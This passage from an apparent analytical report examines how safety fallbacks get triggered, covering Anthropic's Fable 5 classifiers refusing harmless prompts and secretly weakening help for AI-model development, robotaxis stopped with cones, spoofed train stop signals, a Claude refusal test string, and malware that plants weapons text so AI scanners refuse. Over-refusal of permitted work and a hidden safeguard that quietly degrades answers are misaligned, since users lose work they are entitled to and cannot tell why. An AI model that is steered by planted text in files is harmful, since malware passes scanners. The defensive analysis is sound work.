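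Others complained about plain mistakes. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions was sent to Opus. These reports show that the classifiers made mistakes, but not how often. A greeting might also trigger the classifiers because the model read a file or stored memory with it.

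The sharpest criticism concerned a safeguard that users could not see. The day after the launch, Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic had written in Fable's original system card that the model would be less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. Anthropic neither notified users nor switched their requests to Opus. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party digest of the system card, it instead changed the prompt or the model's internal processing, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

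That is a small share, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they were affected. A researcher who got a poor answer might blame the model, the question or their own code. Testers could not separate the safeguard's effect from the model's ability, and users could not report a false trigger they didn't know about.

This safeguard also had a different purpose. Anthropic argued that it would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break the company's rules. But those rules forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the safeguard protected Anthropic's business as well as the public. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the release, objected to calling such measures "safety".

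Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company told the magazine Wired it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The revised system card describes a fallback to an Opus model instead. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Interconnects wrote that the change did not fully restore trust.

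The one advantage of a hidden safeguard is that it gives people testing its limits less feedback. But Anthropic already told users when the classifiers flagged a request about cyberattacks or biology, where it feared the worst misuse. If it could accept giving feedback in those areas, it had little reason to hide the safeguard from people building language models.

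## Reported cases of people tripping a fallback on purpose

A classifier that mistakenly flags a harmless question may also flag text that someone planted to trigger it. Outside the laboratory, people have deliberately stopped robotaxis, trains and language models. The intruders at the Saudi refinery, however, probably triggered its shutdown by accident. The evidence is strongest for the vehicles because many people saw them stop.

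### Cones on robotaxis

In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars belonged to Waymo and General Motors' Cruise. There were dozens of incidents over a few months, according to an NPR report carried by LAist. The group objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. It also wanted to draw attention to a July vote by state regulators on whether to let both companies charge fares and operate throughout the city.

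Mission Local followed the activists one night as they stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street within 45 minutes. In the activists' experience, company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), a car stayed stuck until a technician reset it. LAist says only that someone had to remove the cone.

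Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but that obstructing its cars could cause congestion. Both statements are plausible, because losing one car for ten minutes barely affects a fleet, but that car can block a street. In a post that KSL TV reproduces, the activists joked that Cruise had trapped drivers by stalling two of its cars at opposite ends of a block.

Stopping is reasonable when there is an unknown object on the bonnet, because the object might cover a sensor or be a person. The activists therefore needed no technical skill and could reuse the same cone. They took some legal risk, and one organiser spoke to NPR only anonymously because, as KQED explains, it was unclear whether the protest was legal.

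### False alarms by radio

Polish trains brake when they receive an emergency signal called radio-stop. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions on one Tuesday. Police had arrested two men in Białystok the previous Sunday, so other people could probably send the signal too.

Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) says that prosecutors accuse two men, one of them a police officer, of sending a false stop signal three times in one morning. Railway staff also heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, which suggested sabotage, but the incidents were most likely a prank, according to a leading Polish cybersecurity website. The signals were clearly false and did stop trains, but the senders' motive is less clear.

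The stop signal was easy to fake because the radio system had no encryption and did not check who was sending. CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity team, told The Record that this was by design, so that any train or railway post could stop all the trains nearby (*Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*). A system that accepted only signals with a valid key would prevent pranks, but it might also ignore a real warning from a radio with an outdated key.

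A more modern radio system made the attack harder but did not prevent it. In April 2026, a 23-year-old student in Taiwan sent a false alarm that stopped four high-speed trains for about 45 minutes, according to heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*. Security Affairs' *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack* reports that investigators found the student, a radio enthusiast, had recorded the railway's signals, worked out their settings and programmed them into ordinary radios. He had bought the equipment online.

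### A test string that stopped Claude

A false alarm can reach a language model through any text it reads. Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that made its Claude models refuse to answer, so that developers could test whether their software copes when a classifier stops an answer halfway. Without it, they would have to write a forbidden request to run the test.

The string also worked when it came from somebody else. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, placed it in a file, and Claude stopped as soon as it read the file. An attacker could have put it in a web page, a support ticket, an error log or a shared chat. Many applications resend the whole conversation with every new message, so one copy of the string could block every later answer until someone deleted it. A customer could also have used it to escape an automated compliance check by making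 the checking model refuse.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer works. Before that, it was an unusually reliable trigger, as any developer could confirm in a minute. The evidence that it caused real damage is much weaker. Frichette mentions one piece of malware that used the technique, but describes no service that it disrupted.

A safer test would keep the trigger out of the text. Developers could ask for a test refusal through a separate setting in their request, which a web page or a support ticket can't change.

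### Malware that asks for a refusal

Many software teams now use a language model to check unfamiliar code for malware before they install it. The scanner sends the model an instruction followed by the contents of the file, so a malware writer controls most of what the model reads.

At first, attackers used this to ask for a favourable verdict. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) traces the practice through 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest was a short script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. It opened with a comment telling AI systems that the script only generated prime numbers. The same comment later appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four sources. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes another early attempt, which failed against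 some of the models the company tested.

In June 2026, the security company JFrog found malware that began with a passage about weapons, written to look like something a model must refuse to discuss. The malware was a new sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords and access keys and spreads through packages of shared code. JFrog (2026) had already found a variant of the worm in 96 hijacked package versions on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, concludes that the attackers wanted the scanner to give no verdict rather than a favourable one.

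Getting the model to refuse is easier than getting a favourable verdict. The attacker only has to set off a safeguard that its developers deliberately made cautious, and doesn't have to convince the model of something false about the code.

The security company ESET found another case in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The group had put a request for help with a weapon in a comment, which had no effect when the script ran. ESET calls this technique GuardBreaker. The rest of the script installed a malware downloader that only this group uses. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that Ukraine's cybersecurity agency had described the same chain of infection in July. The agency's description is independent evidence that the attacks took place, but it doesn't show that the comment ever stopped a scanner.

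The trick also appears outside malware in the usual sense. For *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, a researcher who writes as veritas (2026) searched 10,000 websites for scripts that identify visitors by small differences in how their browsers draw an image. One script had function names that suggested poisonings, and a passage in invisible characters with requests for several kinds of forbidden help. It also mentioned political subjects that Chinese models tend to avoid. Whoever wrote the script probably wanted to stop people from using AI to work out what it did.

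The tactic worked on one of the two models veritas tried. OpenAI's Astra refused to analyse the script, even after veritas explained that the alarming names were probably there to cause a refusal. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 analysed it despite the political references. This was an informal test of a single script, but it is direct evidence that such names can make a recent, very capable model refuse.

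Malware can also prevent a verdict without triggering a refusal. ESET mentions a package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the model's input limit before the malicious part. Fadilpašić (2026), in *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*, reports on Mac malware that tries to make AI analysis tools show errors.

### The same file in different models

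JFrog's researchers gave their Shai-Hulud sample to several models in the ways that people normally use them.

| Model | How they used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every way they tried, including a chatbot and a coding agent | Blocked |
| Gemini | Programming interface | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Not broken down by type of access | Found the malware |
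| Qwen | On their own computer | Found the malware |

Cohen attributes the difference to whether a separate guardrail sat in front of the analysis, not to the model's skill. A guardrail is a safety layer around the model, like Fable's classifiers. Gemini's results support this explanation best, because the same model found the malware in one setting and returned nothing in the other. In some blocked cases, the researchers could see the model begin to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail removed everything it had written.

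ChatGPT has safeguards too, so the results probably depended on whether a guardrail reacted to this particular text. The test covered a single file, and Cohen doesn't say how often the researchers repeated it. He expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails. A buyer should therefore test the exact combination of model, guardrail and type of access that a scanner will use, rather than choose a scanner from this table.

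### An attempt is not a success

ESET, JFrog and Cisco sell security products. They have good access to real malware and can show other researchers the samples, so there is little reason to doubt that the samples contained the text. But the companies benefit when customers worry about a new threat. ESET's article recommends that organisations without a round-the-clock security team pay for outside monitoring, which ESET sells.

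The reports on UAC-0099 and Shai-Hulud don't name a victim whose scanner let the malware through because a model refused. ESET infers from the comment that the group expected an AI scanner. This inference is reasonable, since the group also checked for other analysis tools, but the target may not have had an AI scanner.

Fetterman provides the closest thing to a success rate. In tests by Cisco Talos, the best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of runs. This figure covers attempts to influence AI analysis in general, including requests for a favourable verdict. If it held in practice, an attacker who sent 100 packages would get about 35 past a scanner that relied only on a language model. It would matter much less to a company that also used ordinary detection methods. According to an analysis of the Shai-Hulud text quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden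 Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, the text is a practical trick against naive scanners, but conventional rules for recognising malware still work.

### When no answer looks like good news

In all these cases, someone outside the system could set off its trigger with very few resources. The activists reached it through a public street, the student through a radio channel, and the malware authors through the file under inspection. A comment takes even fewer resources than a cone, because its author can copy it into any number of files.

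Passengers notice immediately when a robotaxi or a train stops, but a scanner's refusal may go unnoticed. Suppose a program asks a model for a list of problems in a package and installs the package if the list is empty. The model's refusal is meant to be safe, but it contains no problems, so a carelessly written program may record an empty list and install the malware.

Cohen, ESET and Frichette all recommend that developers plan for refusals. A scanner, for example, needs a third possible result, "no result", besides "safe" and "dangerous". The program must not install a package with no result and must pass it to another check. For this check, Cohen suggests conventional code analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the package can run without doing damage) or a person.

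Conventional analysis would have been enough to detect the Shai-Hulud sample. The package was supposed to contain only definitions for other programs to use, but during installation it ran a script that unpacked and executed a large block of scrambled code. A simple program can detect both signs without interpreting the text about weapons.

The planted text is a useful clue, because ordinary software rarely contains messages to an AI scanner. Fetterman points out that the model has to be able to read the text, so defenders can always search for it. The invisible characters in the script that veritas found are a partial exception, because a person looking at the file would miss them, but a program can convert them to ordinary letters by subtracting the same number from each character's code.

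Fetterman and Cohen also advise developers to mark the file clearly as material to examine, so that the model doesn't treat its contents as instructions. This should help against requests for a favourable verdict, but it may not prevent a refusal, because a guardrail that assesses the whole input can still react to the forbidden subject. Astra refused even though veritas had explained the trick in advance.

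### What the second check costs

The remedy gives attackers a new target because every refusal now creates work. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers published six malicious packages in under 60 seconds during a later wave of the same campaign. SecurityWeek counts 471 malicious files across npm and PyPI, the Python equivalent of npm.

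Suppose an attacker submits six packages a minute for an hour, and all 360 make the scanner refuse. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each one, the attack creates 120 hours of work. A single reviewer would need 15 working days, so a harmless package at the back of the queue would wait three weeks. If an automatic check settles 95% of the cases first, 18 packages remain, which take six hours to review. The checking times and the 95% are invented. The order of the checks therefore matters more than the number of reviewers, much as reducing the robotaxis' questions helped more than adding operators did.

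Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Help Net Security that some of these additional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. If so, a company could run the cheaper checks on every file and use the language model only for files those checks can't classify. It would then pay for fewer model calls, including calls the model refuses, which some providers now charge for.

Once the queue is full, the company has the same choice as an operator whose guard model runs out of time. It can let packages through unchecked, malware included, or hold them all and delay everyone else's software. ESET warns that attackers may steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval just to gain time.

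A company could also reject every file that causes a refusal. This would require no reviewers, but it would block harmless software for fields such as toxicology, where alarming words are normal. It would also let an attacker who managed to add one comment to a popular project block its next release.

Frichette advises operators to set an alert for sudden increases in refusals and to isolate the sessions that cause them. A code collection could similarly limit how many unchecked packages each account can have in the queue, so that one sender can't fill it. That would stop a newcomer with a single account, but the attackers in the later wave used stolen access tokens, so their packages came from already trusted accounts.
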